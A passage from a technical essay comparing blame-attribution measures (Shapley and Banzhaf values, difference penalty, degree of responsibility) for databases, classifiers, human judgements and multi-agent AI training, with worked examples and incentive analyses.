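Database researchers have run into this disagreement when measuring how much each stored fact contributes to a query's answer. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) treats the facts as players and the answer as the value of the game. In one example, a database contains six links, and a query returns "yes" if some route leads from one point to another. One link connects the points directly, two form a second route, and three form a third.

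| Link | Difference penalty | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direct link | 0 | 1/3 | 35/60 | 21/32 |
| Each link on the two-step route | 0 | 1/3 | 8/60 | 7/32 |
| Each link on the three-step route | 0 | 1/3 | 3/60 | 3/32 |

Every link has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because we must remove two other links, one from each of the other routes, before the answer depends on it. Livshits and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, since the direct link forms a route by itself and the others form routes only in combination. The Shapley values add up to 1 and the Banzhaf values to 44/32.

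Babak Salimi and colleagues proposed a "causal effect" score for facts, and Livshits and colleagues showed that it is the Banzhaf value. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) uses a version that gives every group a weight of 1. This makes the score a count instead of an average, so the direct link would score 21 instead of 21/32.

Some queries return a number, like the pollution harm. For example, a database lists papers with 40 citations in total. Alice is the only author of papers with 20 citations between them. Cathy wrote one paper with 12 citations alone, and another with 8 together with Bob and David. The difference penalty gives Alice 20, Cathy 12 and the other two 0, so nobody is credited with the joint paper's 8 citations. The Shapley value splits them equally among its three authors, which gives Alice 20, Cathy 14⅔, and Bob and David 2⅔ each. The Banzhaf value gives each of the three only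 2 of the 8, so the four scores add up to 38. Livshits and colleagues doubt that the degree of responsibility can handle such amounts. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (2025) notes that researchers in this field have explored applications of the degree of responsibility less than those of the Shapley value.

### Explaining a classifier's decision

A similar question arises when a program refuses someone a loan and the applicant wants to know which item in the application was to blame. SHAP, a widely used method, applies the Shapley value to this question, treating the applicant's features, such as age or number of recent credit checks, as the players. The value of a group of features is the program's average decision when those features stay as they are for the applicant and the rest vary as they do in the population.

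In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), Bertossi, Li and colleagues propose a rival score, RESP, based on the degree of responsibility. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. RESP redraws one feature from the population, measures how far the average decision falls below 1, and divides this by one plus the number of other features that had to change first. For example, if redrawing the number of recent credit checks would lead to approval 30% of the time, that feature scores 0.3. If a feature matters only after we change the applicant's age, and redrawing it then leads to approval 40% of the time, it scores 0.4/2 = 0.2.

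Redrawing a feature's value from the population avoids having to choose a single default. In an example from Bertossi and colleagues, the bank finds one past customer who got the loan and differed from the applicant only in being born in Luxembourg. Being born there would change the decision, but it is rare, so place of birth gets a very low score.

SHAP averages over groups of every size. In the largest group, all the other features keep the applicant's values, and this group's part of the SHAP score equals 1/n of the RESP score when no other feature has to change, where n is the number of features. That RESP score is the difference penalty again, averaged over redraws. The two scores otherwise differ, and only the SHAP score can be negative.

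Bertossi and colleagues compared the methods on credit data that the scoring company FICO released for a public challenge. Their classifier used 23 features and classified 1,020 people in the test set as high risk. Their reference was an earlier explanation method that was designed for this type of classifier and has access to its internal weights. RESP agreed reasonably well with the reference method, and both most often ranked the time since the last credit inquiry first. They differed mainly on an outside agency's risk estimate, which was RESP's second most common top feature but never ranked first in the reference method. In one case, raising this estimate from 61 to 81 would have reversed the decision, while changing either of the reference method's two highest-ranked features would not have.

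That example favours RESP, but the experiment is a weak test of RESP against SHAP. The researchers had to use a different model of the population for each, because each score was impractical or meaningless under the other's model. For RESP they assumed that features vary independently, and for SHAP they used the recorded applicants. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference. They also let RESP change at most one other feature, which left 101 of the 1,020 people with no explanation.

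RESP fails on recorded applicants because it needs pairs of records that differ in a single feature. With 30 features of ten possible values each and 10,000 records, a random applicant has about a 0.02% chance or less of getting any score under the researchers' formula, even if eight other features may change. An investigator with only the logs of an AI agent's past runs would face the same shortage of matching cases.

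### Which scores match people's judgements?

Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people recruited online to judge contestants in a game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. The rules for winning varied between teams. In some, every player had to succeed, and in others one success was enough. The participants first rated how critical one player, A, was to the team's result. They then saw who had succeeded and rated A's responsibility for the win or loss.

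The but-for test alone had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings of responsibility, and the degree of responsibility had 0.77. Adding a measure of how critical A was raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.90. This measure is 1 if the team can't win without A, and 1 divided by the number of interchangeable players if one of them is enough. The small gap between the but-for test and the degree of responsibility is expected, because their predictions for these 36 situations had a correlation of 0.97 with each other.

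The scores differ more clearly in particular situations. In one set, the rule for winning stayed the same and only the other players' results varied. People rated A's responsibility at 48 out of 100 on average when two other results would have had to change to make A decisive, and at 58 when one would have. They gave 82 and 90 in the two situations where A was already decisive. The difference penalty is 0 in the first two situations, so it doesn't reflect the responsibility people assign there. The degree of responsibility is 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1, which is consistent with the order of people's ratings.

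In another set of cases, the degree of responsibility ranks situations in the opposite order to people's judgments. Suppose all four players fail. If every player had to succeed, any one failure was enough to lose the game, and A's degree of responsibility is 1/4. If one success would have won it, the loss needed all four failures, and A's degree is 1. People held A more responsible in the first situation. The difference penalty also ranks the second situation higher, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, while the Shapley value (1/4) and the Banzhaf value (1/8) are the same in both. The harm A would have caused by failing alone matches people's order, since it is 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. People seem to give some weight to whether an act was enough by itself, as well as to whether it made a difference.

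An earlier experiment by the same three researchers gives some support to averaging over groups. To win, a team needed players C and D to succeed, and at least one of A and B. When all four failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B. All four have a degree of responsibility of 1/3 and a difference penalty of 0. The Shapley value is 5/12 for C and D and 1/12 for A and B, and the Banzhaf value is 3/8 and 1/8, so both match the order in which people assigned blame. Changing the results of two other players is enough to make any player decisive, but there are more ways to do this for C than for A. The researchers extended the degree of responsibility to count these ways, which Baier and colleagues criticize the original measure for ignoring.

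When one act preempts another, people's judgments agree with the degree of responsibility. Gerstenberg and Lagnado report a study by David Mandel in which one attacker gives a man a lethal poison, and another kills him by different means before it takes effect. Participants rated the act that killed him as the more important cause, although his death was already almost certain. The Shapley and Banzhaf values give the two attackers equal shares of responsibility for the death if the game records only who acted.

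None of the four scores accounts for the order in which people act. In a study that Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe, two people each toss a coin and both win $1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails, and they win nothing. Of the participants, 92% said Jones would blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. The result depended equally on both tosses, so all four scores are the same for Jones and Cooper. People may therefore blame the last AI agent in a chain more than its score would suggest, although all the actors in these experiments were human and judgements of software could differ.

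## Which fairness and incentive properties can one measure have together?

Neither the worked cases nor people's judgements single out one measure. Another way to choose is to list the properties a good measure should have and check which of them one measure can satisfy together. Triantafyllou and colleagues do this in their 2021 paper on blame attribution, for teams of agents that share one reward. They score the agents' policies by the team's average result, not by what went wrong in a single run. The harm to divide is the gap between the team's expected reward and the highest expected reward it could have achieved. A group's preventable harm is the part of this gap that the group could have closed by switching to its best joint policy while the other agents kept theirs.

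The seven main properties are:

- Validity: the agents' shares never add up to more than the total harm.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to exactly the total harm.
- Rationality: no group's combined share exceeds the harm that the group could have prevented.
- Symmetry: two agents that add equally to every group's preventable harm get the same share.
- Invariance (the null player axiom): an agent that adds nothing to any group gets 0.
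- Contribution monotonicity (Young's condition): if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's share never rises when it switches to a policy that makes the joint result no worse, with the others held fixed.

In the table, the difference penalty uses the agent's best policy as the default action, so it equals the harm the agent could have prevented alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this method "marginal contribution". They did not assess the degree of responsibility, so the last column is derived from that measure's definition.

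| Property | Difference penalty | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation | Degree of responsibility (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | no | weaker version | no |
| Rationality | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
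| Contribution monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker version | no |

### The degree of responsibility

The derived column treats the harm as a single event worth 1 and uses the modified definition of causes. It assumes a model that contains only the agents' acts, where each agent acts once and does not react to the others.

Two agents whose acts were both needed score 1 each, which breaks validity and efficiency. In the 40 GB disk example, the agent and the person score 1/2 each although neither could have prevented the crash alone, which breaks rationality. The other fairness properties hold because the score depends only on which groups could have prevented the event. They can fail in richer models, where Suzy and Billy's different scores break symmetry and the bodyguard's score of 1/2 breaks invariance.

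Performance monotonicity fails in a way that is hard to object to. Suppose the agent had written 20 GB to the 40 GB disk instead of 50 GB, while the person still copied 50 GB. The database would still have crashed, but the agent's score would have been 0 instead of 1/2, because its files alone would no longer have been enough to cause a crash. Performance monotonicity requires the same blame in both cases, because neither policy leads to a worse result than the other.

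Agents that act many times create a more serious problem. If a score were 1 divided by the number of actions that would have had to change, an agent that lost a game with one bad move would score 1, and an agent that lost it with three would score only 1/3. The m/k score that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed in 2022 gives 1 in both cases. They describe this as an incentive similar to performance monotonicity. *Audita*, a system that Du and Chen (2026) propose for auditing accidents caused by groups of AI agents and machines, guards against the same problem by merging messages from one author that were jointly needed.

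### Too much blame or too little

A measure without efficiency can count the same harm twice or miss it altogether, as the difference penalty did on the two disks. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) demonstrates both errors on failures of a single AI agent, treating the steps of its run as the actors. The method goes back to one step, draws a new action there, continues the run many times and records how much less often it fails. Suppose the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. If the other step keeps its bad action, each step looks fully responsible and the two effects add up to about 2. If the method also redraws the other step, each step looks irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each step 0.5.

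The difference penalty also misses work that agents duplicate. In one workflow from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference scores for three agents' contributions are 3, 11 and 0, but removing one agent at a time gives scores of 0, 8 and 0. These numbers would result if the first two agents both covered the same 6 points of work and the second alone covered another 8.

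Max-efficient rationality avoids excess blame by making rationality a strict rule. It assigns as much blame as possible but doesn't blame any group for more harm than it could have prevented. The idea comes from the core, a concept in cooperative game theory that sets the same limits but also requires the shares to add up to the whole harm, which may be impossible when the limits are tight. On the 40 GB disk, neither actor could have prevented the crash alone, so each has a limit of 0 and neither gets any blame for the 12 hours.

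On the 60 GB disk, the limit is 12 hours for the agent, 12 for the person and 12 for the two together. Assigning 6 hours to each meets these limits, and so does assigning 12 to one and 0 to the other. The method does not choose between these splits, which is why it lacks symmetry. An evaluator has to add a tie-breaking rule.

### Why efficiency conflicts with incentives

The Shapley value has every property in the table except rationality and performance monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no measure can add performance monotonicity to efficiency, symmetry and invariance. Their proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2 and then receive a joint reward:

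| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

The best possible reward is 2, so the harm is 2 minus the reward. If both agents choose 0, the harm is 2, and either agent could have prevented all of it by choosing 2 instead. Because the agents are interchangeable, symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to 2, so each agent's blame is 1.

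Now agent 1 switches to action 1 while agent 2 still chooses 0. The reward rises to 0.9 and the harm falls to 1.1. The reward now stays at 0.9 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 could still prevent the whole harm by choosing 2, and agent 2 would add nothing to that. Agent 2's blame is therefore 0 by invariance, and agent 1's is 1.1 by efficiency. Agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the joint result, which violates performance monotonicity.

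The proof does not need symmetry, because the same argument applies to agent 2 if it switches to action 1 instead. By performance monotonicity, each agent's blame when both choose 0 must be at least the 1.1 it would get after switching. The two shares would then add up to at least 2.2, but efficiency requires a total of 2. So efficiency, invariance and performance monotonicity conflict on their own.

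Giving up any one of these three properties removes the conflict. An equal split of the harm is efficient and symmetric, and every agent's share falls when the joint result improves. But it violates invariance, because after agent 1's switch it assigns agent 2 a blame of 0.55 for a harm that agent 2 could not have reduced. Without efficiency, a rule that assigns everybody 0 satisfies all the other properties in the list, but it is uninformative. The difference penalty is more useful. It assigns a penalty of 2 to each agent when both choose 0, and a penalty of 1.1 to agent 1 after the switch.

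The conflict also arises when agents are compared with a default action instead of their best policies. In the 60 GB disk example, if the default is to write nothing, the agent and the person each have a Shapley value of 6 hours. Suppose the agent takes the database offline instead of writing its logs, and the staff lose 7 hours whether or not the person copies any video. The harm falls from 12 hours to 7, but the agent's Shapley value rises from 6 hours to 7, because adding the person to any group no longer increases the harm.

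### Later work built on Shapley's axioms

Researchers who have since applied the Shapley value to AI systems usually prove or cite its fairness axioms but not performance monotonicity. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes a system's risk, relative to a safe baseline, to individual actions and proves efficiency, symmetry, invariance and linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley shares to turn a team's reward into a reward for each language model in it, and says that this prevents credit inflation and free-riding. Efficiency and invariance support that claim, but they do not guarantee that a model's share improves when the model improves the team's result.

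Mu and Najib measure agents' responsibility for the probability of an outcome and prove a property they call monotonicity, which concerns the outcome rather than the agent's behaviour. It states that an agent is at least as responsible for a broader outcome as for a narrower outcome included in it. Even this fails in a simple case. Suppose a driver takes a road with a 0.5 chance of arriving more than an hour late and a 0.6 chance of arriving late at all, while the chances on the alternative road are 0 and 0.4. The driver's responsibility is 0.5 for being more than an hour late but only 0.2 for being late, because much of the risk of being late was unavoidable.

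Their measure also violates performance monotonicity. Suppose the agents in the three-action game receive no reward but risk a crash. The probability of a crash is 1 if both choose 0, 0 in the three cases that previously had a reward of 2, and 0.55 in the rest. If both choose 0 and agent 1 then switches to action 1, the probability of a crash falls from 1 to 0.55, but agent 1's responsibility rises from 0.5 to 0.55. This matters for their work because they also study agents that trade off responsibility against reward.

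### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise between efficiency and good incentives. An agent is pivotal if adding it to some group raises the harm that the group could have prevented, or equivalently if its Shapley value is above 0. For each non-empty group, the method divides the group's preventable harm equally among its pivotal members. An agent's blame is the average of its shares over all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, where n is the number of agents.

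When both agents choose 0 in the game above, agent 1 gets 2 from the group containing only itself, 1 from the pair and 0 from the group containing only agent 2, so its average blame is 1. If it switches to action 1, agent 2 is no longer pivotal, so agent 1 gets 1.1 from its own group, 1.1 from the pair and 0 from agent 2's group. Its blame falls to 2.2/3, or about 0.73.

However, average participation guarantees performance monotonicity only if the same agents are pivotal before and after the switch. If we replace every 0.9 in the game with 0.3, the switch by agent 1 still improves the result, but agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 3.4/3, or about 1.13, because it no longer shares the pair's preventable harm with agent 2. The total blame equals the average preventable harm of all the non-empty groups, a condition called average efficiency, so it is usually less than the harm.

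Equal division within groups can also blame an agent for more harm than it caused. In the earlier pollution case, the difference penalty, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value all assign the two factories the 90 and 10 units they released. Average participation assigns the larger factory (90 + 50)/3, or about 47 units, and the smaller one (10 + 50)/3, or 20 units, which is twice what it released. If the smaller factory released only a tiny amount, it would still get about 15 units, but if it released nothing, it would get 0.

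Average participation is the only method that satisfies average efficiency, symmetry, invariance and two conditions on how blame may change while the same agents remain pivotal. The first is that an agent's blame may not fall if the preventable harm of every group that contains it stays the same or rises. The second is that, of two agents, the one whose groups' preventable harm has risen more must get the larger increase in blame. These two conditions are harder to justify independently than Shapley's axioms. They depend only on how much harm an agent's groups could have prevented, not on how much the agent adds to those groups, which is why the smaller factory gets so much blame.

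### The properties in two simulations

To test performance monotonicity, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a grid of 64 cells in which two agents control one moving piece. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly bad cell and 0.5 for a dangerous cell. Agent 1 steers, but it partly misjudges the penalties for slightly bad and dangerous cells. Agent 2 can replace any move with the best one, for a penalty of 0.05.

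Agent 2 learned its policy using an assumed probability that agent 1 follows the best route rather than its own habits. The true probability was 0.4, and the researchers varied the assumed one. Agent 2's policy is the best response to agent 1 when it assumes 0.4, so a measure that rewards good performance should give it the least blame at that value. The difference penalty and average participation did so, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values did not. Max-efficient rationality matched the difference penalty in this experiment because the researchers broke ties by giving agent 2 as much blame as possible.

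With two agents, the Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same formula, which shows why both fail. Agent 2's share is the average of two gaps. The first is how much better it could have done with the real agent 1, and the second is how far the team would fall short of its best result if agent 1 responded perfectly to agent 2's policy. To minimize its blame, agent 2 must therefore do well on average across the real agent 1 and a perfect one. Overriding a perfect agent 1 carries a 0.05 penalty and achieves nothing, so the least-blamed policy probably overrides less than the real agent 1's mistakes justify.

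The second simulation uses the graph described earlier, with four agents of weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 who always choose the upper level. A step succeeded only if the agents on the lower level had a combined weight of at least 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version, which required at least one, two, three or four agents respectively. The table gives each method's total blame as a multiple of the loss, calculated from these thresholds. The last column applies the degree of responsibility to a single failed step and is again derived, not taken from the paper.

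| Fewest agents needed | Difference penalty | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation | Degree of responsibility (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 2/15 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/15 | 1 |

The Banzhaf totals of 3/2 given earlier assume equal weights. With the real weights, a group reaches the threshold of 7 only if it includes agents 3 and 4, or agent 4 and the two lighter agents. Only five of the 15 possible groups could then have prevented the failure, and only two could have at a threshold of 9.

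The difference penalty and max-efficient rationality assign no blame when preventing the harm requires coordination. Average participation assigns some, but very little when many agents are needed. If preventing a harm takes all ten members of a team, their shares add up to only 1/1023 of the harm, even though together they could have prevented it. These totals follow from the definitions, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but does not test whether any of the methods is right.

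### When the evaluator is unsure what the agents did

An evaluator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from records of their behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method Blackstone-consistent if it never assigns an agent more blame when these policies are uncertain than it would with full information. The name refers to the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

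Suppose that in the game with three actions the evaluator knows that agent 2 chose 0, but not whether agent 1 chose 0 or 1. The Shapley values are 1 and 1 in the first case and 1.1 and 0 in the second. The evaluator could handle this uncertainty in three ways:

- Guess. If the evaluator assumes that agent 1 chose 0 but it really chose 1, agent 2 gets a blame of 1 for a harm it could not have reduced.
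- Assume the best result that fits the evidence. This means assuming that agent 1 chose 1, which gives shares of 1.1 and 0. The total can't exceed the real harm, but if agent 1 really chose 0, its own share is 0.1 too high.
- Give each agent the lowest blame it gets in any case that fits the evidence. Agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 0, so nobody gets too much.

The third method is Blackstone-consistent, but its total of 1 is below the real harm, which is either 2 or 1.1. In the two simulations, treating the estimated policies as correct typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent Shapley value never gave any agent too much blame, but its total blame shrank as the uncertainty grew. It also took longer to compute, about 92 seconds instead of 2 in the graph simulation.

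The change affected the difference penalty and max-efficient rationality most. Their Blackstone-consistent versions assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small. These versions compare a pessimistic estimate of what the agents could have achieved with an optimistic estimate of what they did achieve, which can easily remove the gap between the two. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information, although the Shapley value still assigned more in total. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that smaller penalties may encourage bad behaviour, so protecting agents from unjust blame may weaken their incentive to do better.

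Du and Chen apply a similar principle to the degree of responsibility, but report a range instead of only the lowest score. In their system, every agent signs its messages, and a tamper-evident record stores them. If messages are missing, the system computes the degree for every way of filling the gaps that fits the rest of the record. Suppose that one agent's command caused an accident, and that another agent may have sent a message, now missing, that was also enough to cause it. The first agent's degree is 1/2 if the other agent sent that message and 1 if it did not, so the system reports the range 1/2 to 1. Deleting or forging messages can't raise the lower end for an agent whose own messages are all verified. The upper end shows how responsible the agent may have been, which a Blackstone-consistent score would leave out.

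This protection covers changes to the record but not what other agents do during the incident. Du and Chen describe an agent that issues a harmful command only if it receives a message from an innocent colleague. The harm then really depends on the message, so the colleague's degree of responsibility is 1. Their system therefore finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a rule registered in advance.

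Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a road accident in which one driver ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash, while the other obeyed the law but could probably have avoided it by speeding. Their measures assign more blame to the driver who obeyed the law, because only that driver could have prevented the harm. Du and Chen's system reports breaches of duty separately from causation, so it could record that only the first driver broke a rule and only the second affected the outcome.

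## Does an agent that minimises its share of the harm also minimise the harm?

Under the Shapley value, an agent's blame can rise when its behaviour improves the joint result, as the impossibility proof showed. An agent penalised for its blame during training learns to prefer the action with the lowest blame when task rewards are equal, even if another action would cause less harm.

### What a semivalue penalty makes an agent minimise

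Let H(a, S) be the harm when the agent takes action a, the actors in group S act as they really do, and all remaining actors take their default actions. The agent's marginal contribution to S is H(a, S) − H(default, S). A semivalue averages these differences with weights p(|S|) that add up to 1, so

score of a = Σ p(|S|) × H(a, S) − Σ p(|S|) × H(default, S).

The second sum doesn't contain a, so it is the same for every action. The action with the lowest score is therefore the one with the lowest first sum. The first sum is an average of the harm over many situations, and in all but one of them at least one other actor refrains from what they are really doing.

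In the real situation, S contains everyone else. The difference penalty gives that situation a weight of 1. With n actors, the Shapley value gives it a weight of 1/n and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/2^(n−1). For ten actors, these weights are 1/10 and 1/512.

Suppose action y really causes g more hours of harm than action x, but x would cause h more hours than y on average in the imagined situations. An agent with a Shapley penalty prefers y whenever (n − 1) × h is greater than g. With ten actors, if x is one hour worse on average in the imagined situations, the agent prefers y even when y really causes almost nine more hours of harm. The same reversal is possible for every semivalue except the difference penalty, because the others all give some weight to an imagined situation in which the harm can be as large as we like.

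The derivation also shows that the agent's own default action doesn't affect which action it learns to take, since the default appears only in the second sum. If the agent's default on the 60 GB disk is the 15 GB compressed log, its difference penalty is 0 for writing the full logs and −12 for writing nothing, so it still learns to write nothing. But if the designer rounds negative penalties up to 0, both penalties are 0 and the penalty no longer favours writing nothing. The other actors' defaults do matter under the Shapley value, because they determine what happens in the imagined situations.

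All this assumes the other actors do the same things whatever the agent does. If they react to the agent, as the three marksmen reacted to the man with the shotgun, H has to include their reactions.

### A task with two methods

Suppose an agent must produce a report and can use either of two methods. Method x leaves behind large temporary files, and method y sends a lot of data over the network. Another agent has started a clean-up job, which deletes temporary files but slows the network. The table gives the hours of work the staff lose.

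| The first agent's action | The clean-up runs | The clean-up does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Method x | 2 | 6 |
| Method y | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

The clean-up is in fact running, so x is the better method. The agent has to produce the report, so it can't choose "neither", but "neither" is still its default action.

| Penalty | Method x | Method y | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
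| Difference penalty | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | x |
| Shapley value | (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | y |
| Degree of responsibility for a loss of at least 1 hour | 1/2 | 0 | y |
| Degree of responsibility for a loss of at least 2 hours | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Degree of responsibility for a loss of at least 3 hours | 0 | 1 | x |

The Shapley value, like the Banzhaf value, penalises x for the 6 hours that the staff would have lost without the clean-up, even though the clean-up was running.

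As with the two factories, the degree of responsibility depends on which event we name. Both methods lead to a loss of at least 2 hours that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, so both score 1. A loss of at least 1 hour would have happened anyway because of the clean-up. Method x still counts as a cause of that loss because x alone would have produced it, but method y does not, because y alone would have caused no loss.

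A designer could avoid choosing an event by calculating the degree of responsibility for every whole hour of the loss and adding up the results. That gives 1.5 for x and 2 for y, which is the right order. But this doesn't always work. If the clean-up alone caused a loss of 4 hours, and the loss with the clean-up running were 5 hours for x and 6 for y, the sums would be 3 for x and 2 for y, which is the wrong order.

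The Shapley value's imagined situations would be useful if the agent had to choose a method without knowing whether the clean-up would run. If the clean-up runs in a fraction q of cases, the average loss is 6 − 4q hours for x and 3q hours for y, so x is better only if q is above 6/7. An agent trained on the difference penalty over many runs learns to choose the better method, because its average penalty equals the average harm minus a term that doesn't depend on its choice. An agent trained on the Shapley value learns as if the clean-up ran half as often as it does, so it chooses y even when the clean-up always runs.

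*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes CREDIT, a method that builds several versions of a task which look the same to the agent but differ in a hidden fact. CREDIT replays the agents' behaviour in each version, with and without a query that would reveal the fact, and uses the results to choose better prompts. The agent might really be in any of these versions, whereas the Shapley value uses groups of actors whether or not they could ever occur.

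The problem also arises when the comparison is with each actor's best action. In Mu and Najib's snowy junction example, neither car brakes, and the second car could have lowered the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.6 by braking. Suppose a crash is a loss of 10 and the delay from braking is a loss of 3 for the second car. Braking would reduce the expected loss from a crash by 4, which is more than the delay. But the car's Shapley value is only 0.24, so braking would reduce its penalty by only 2.4, and a car trained on this penalty wouldn't brake. The Shapley value is this low because half of its weight goes to the hypothetical case where the first car brakes, in which braking by the second car would lower the probability of a crash by only 0.08.

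### When both agents are learning

The analysis so far assumes that the other actors' behaviour is fixed, which is reasonable if they are people or finished software. But when designers train several agents together, each agent's best action depends on what the others learn.

Suppose two agents share the 40 GB disk, and each can write 50 GB of logs for a task reward of 5. One hour of lost work cancels one unit of reward (λ = 1). If both write, they earn 10 in total and the staff lose 12 hours, so it would be better if neither did. But the difference penalty is 0 for both, so an agent that stops writing loses its reward of 5 without lowering its penalty. Both agents writing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

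The Shapley value assigns each agent 6 hours. Writing now has a net value of 5 − 6 = −1, so each agent does better by stopping. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and multiplying it by the 12 hours gives the same result.

Raising λ doesn't remove this equilibrium of the difference penalty, but it makes the agents less likely to end up there. Suppose the other agent writes with probability p at some stage of training. Writing then adds 12 × (1 − p) hours of harm on average, so at λ = 1 an agent learns to write only if p is above 7/12, or about 58%. Two agents that start by writing half the time will therefore both learn to stop, while two that already learned to write their logs on earlier tasks will keep doing so. At λ = 10 the threshold rises to about 96%.

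The result reverses when a harm requires both agents. On the 60 GB disk, suppose each agent earns a task reward of 8 for writing. If only one writes, the database stays up and the total is 8. If both write, the total is 16 − 12 = 4.

| Penalty when both write | Charge per agent | An agent's gain from writing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty | 12 | 8 − 12 = −4 | One agent stops |
| Shapley value | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Both go on writing |
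| Degree of responsibility × 12 hours | 12 | 8 − 12 = −4 | One agent stops |

An agent that stops writing saves the staff 12 hours, but its Shapley penalty falls by only 6. Doubling λ would correct this case but over-penalise an agent that crashes the database alone. That agent's Shapley value is already 12 hours, so its penalty would be 24, which could deter it from work worth more than the damage.

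The degree of responsibility does well in both cases because it divides the harm by the number of agents that must stop to prevent it. If k others must stop before the harm depends on an agent, that number is k + 1 and the agent's share is 1/(k + 1). Suppose three agents act, any two are enough to cause a loss of 12 hours, and each earns a reward of 5. It is worthwhile for two of them to stop, because they give up 10 to save 12. Under the degree of responsibility, each agent's penalty is 6, which exceeds its reward, so one stops. The remaining two then face a penalty of 12 each, so another stops. Each agent's penalty is only 4 under the Shapley value and 0 under the difference penalty, so all three continue. This advantage of the degree of responsibility depends on the agents being interchangeable and the harm being all-or-nothing.

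### What groups of learning agents settle on

The difference penalty has a guarantee that partly makes up for its failure on overdetermined harms. Let total welfare be the sum of all the agents' task rewards minus λ times the harm. When one agent changes its action, its own penalised reward and total welfare change by the same amount, provided that its action doesn't affect the others' task rewards. The joint action with the highest total welfare is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because any agent that gained by deviating would raise total welfare above its maximum. If the agents change their actions one at a time, each to raise its own penalised reward, total welfare never falls. They can still stop short of the best joint action, as on the 40 GB disk, where two agents would have to change at once.

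Agents with Shapley penalties also reach a stable set of actions if they improve one at a time, but they jointly reduce a different quantity. For two agents, it is half the sum of the harm when both act, the harm when only the first acts and the harm when only the second acts, each minus the harm when neither acts. On the 60 GB disk, this quantity is only 6 hours when the real loss is 12, so both agents keep writing.

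Economists and computer scientists have studied the same difference in games where agents choose which shared resources to use and split the costs. They compare the total cost in the best equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost, and call the ratio the price of stability. For the difference penalty it is 1, by the argument above. *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014) proves upper limits for Shapley shares:

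- If each extra user of a resource adds less cost than the one before, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for n agents.
- If each extra user adds more, the ratio is at most n.
- If costs can follow any pattern, it is at most n times the sum in the first case.

For ten agents these limits are about 2.9, 10 and 29. The ratio may be much closer to 1 in real games, but the first limit can't be lowered in general. *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012) reports that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to that limit in games where agents build a network of one-way links and share its cost.

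These games always have an equilibrium, but not every use of Shapley shares guarantees one. In *Compensation Design* (2026), a designer must pay agents within a fixed budget without knowing what taking part costs each of them, and paying Shapley shares can leave no equilibrium in which every agent settles on one definite action. The paper also describes Adrian Vetta's 2002 result, which limits how bad the equilibria can be when agents receive their marginal contributions and each extra contributor adds less benefit than the one before. Overdetermined harms don't meet that second condition, because none of the harm is prevented until the last agent stops.

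### Scores that move in steps

A learning agent needs its score to change when its behaviour gets slightly better, but the degree of responsibility often stays the same. Suppose an agent causes an outage of 10 hours and we score its responsibility for "an outage of more than one hour". If it learns to limit the outage to 2 hours, its score stays at 1. But shortening the outage from 61 minutes to 59 lowers its score from 1 to 0.

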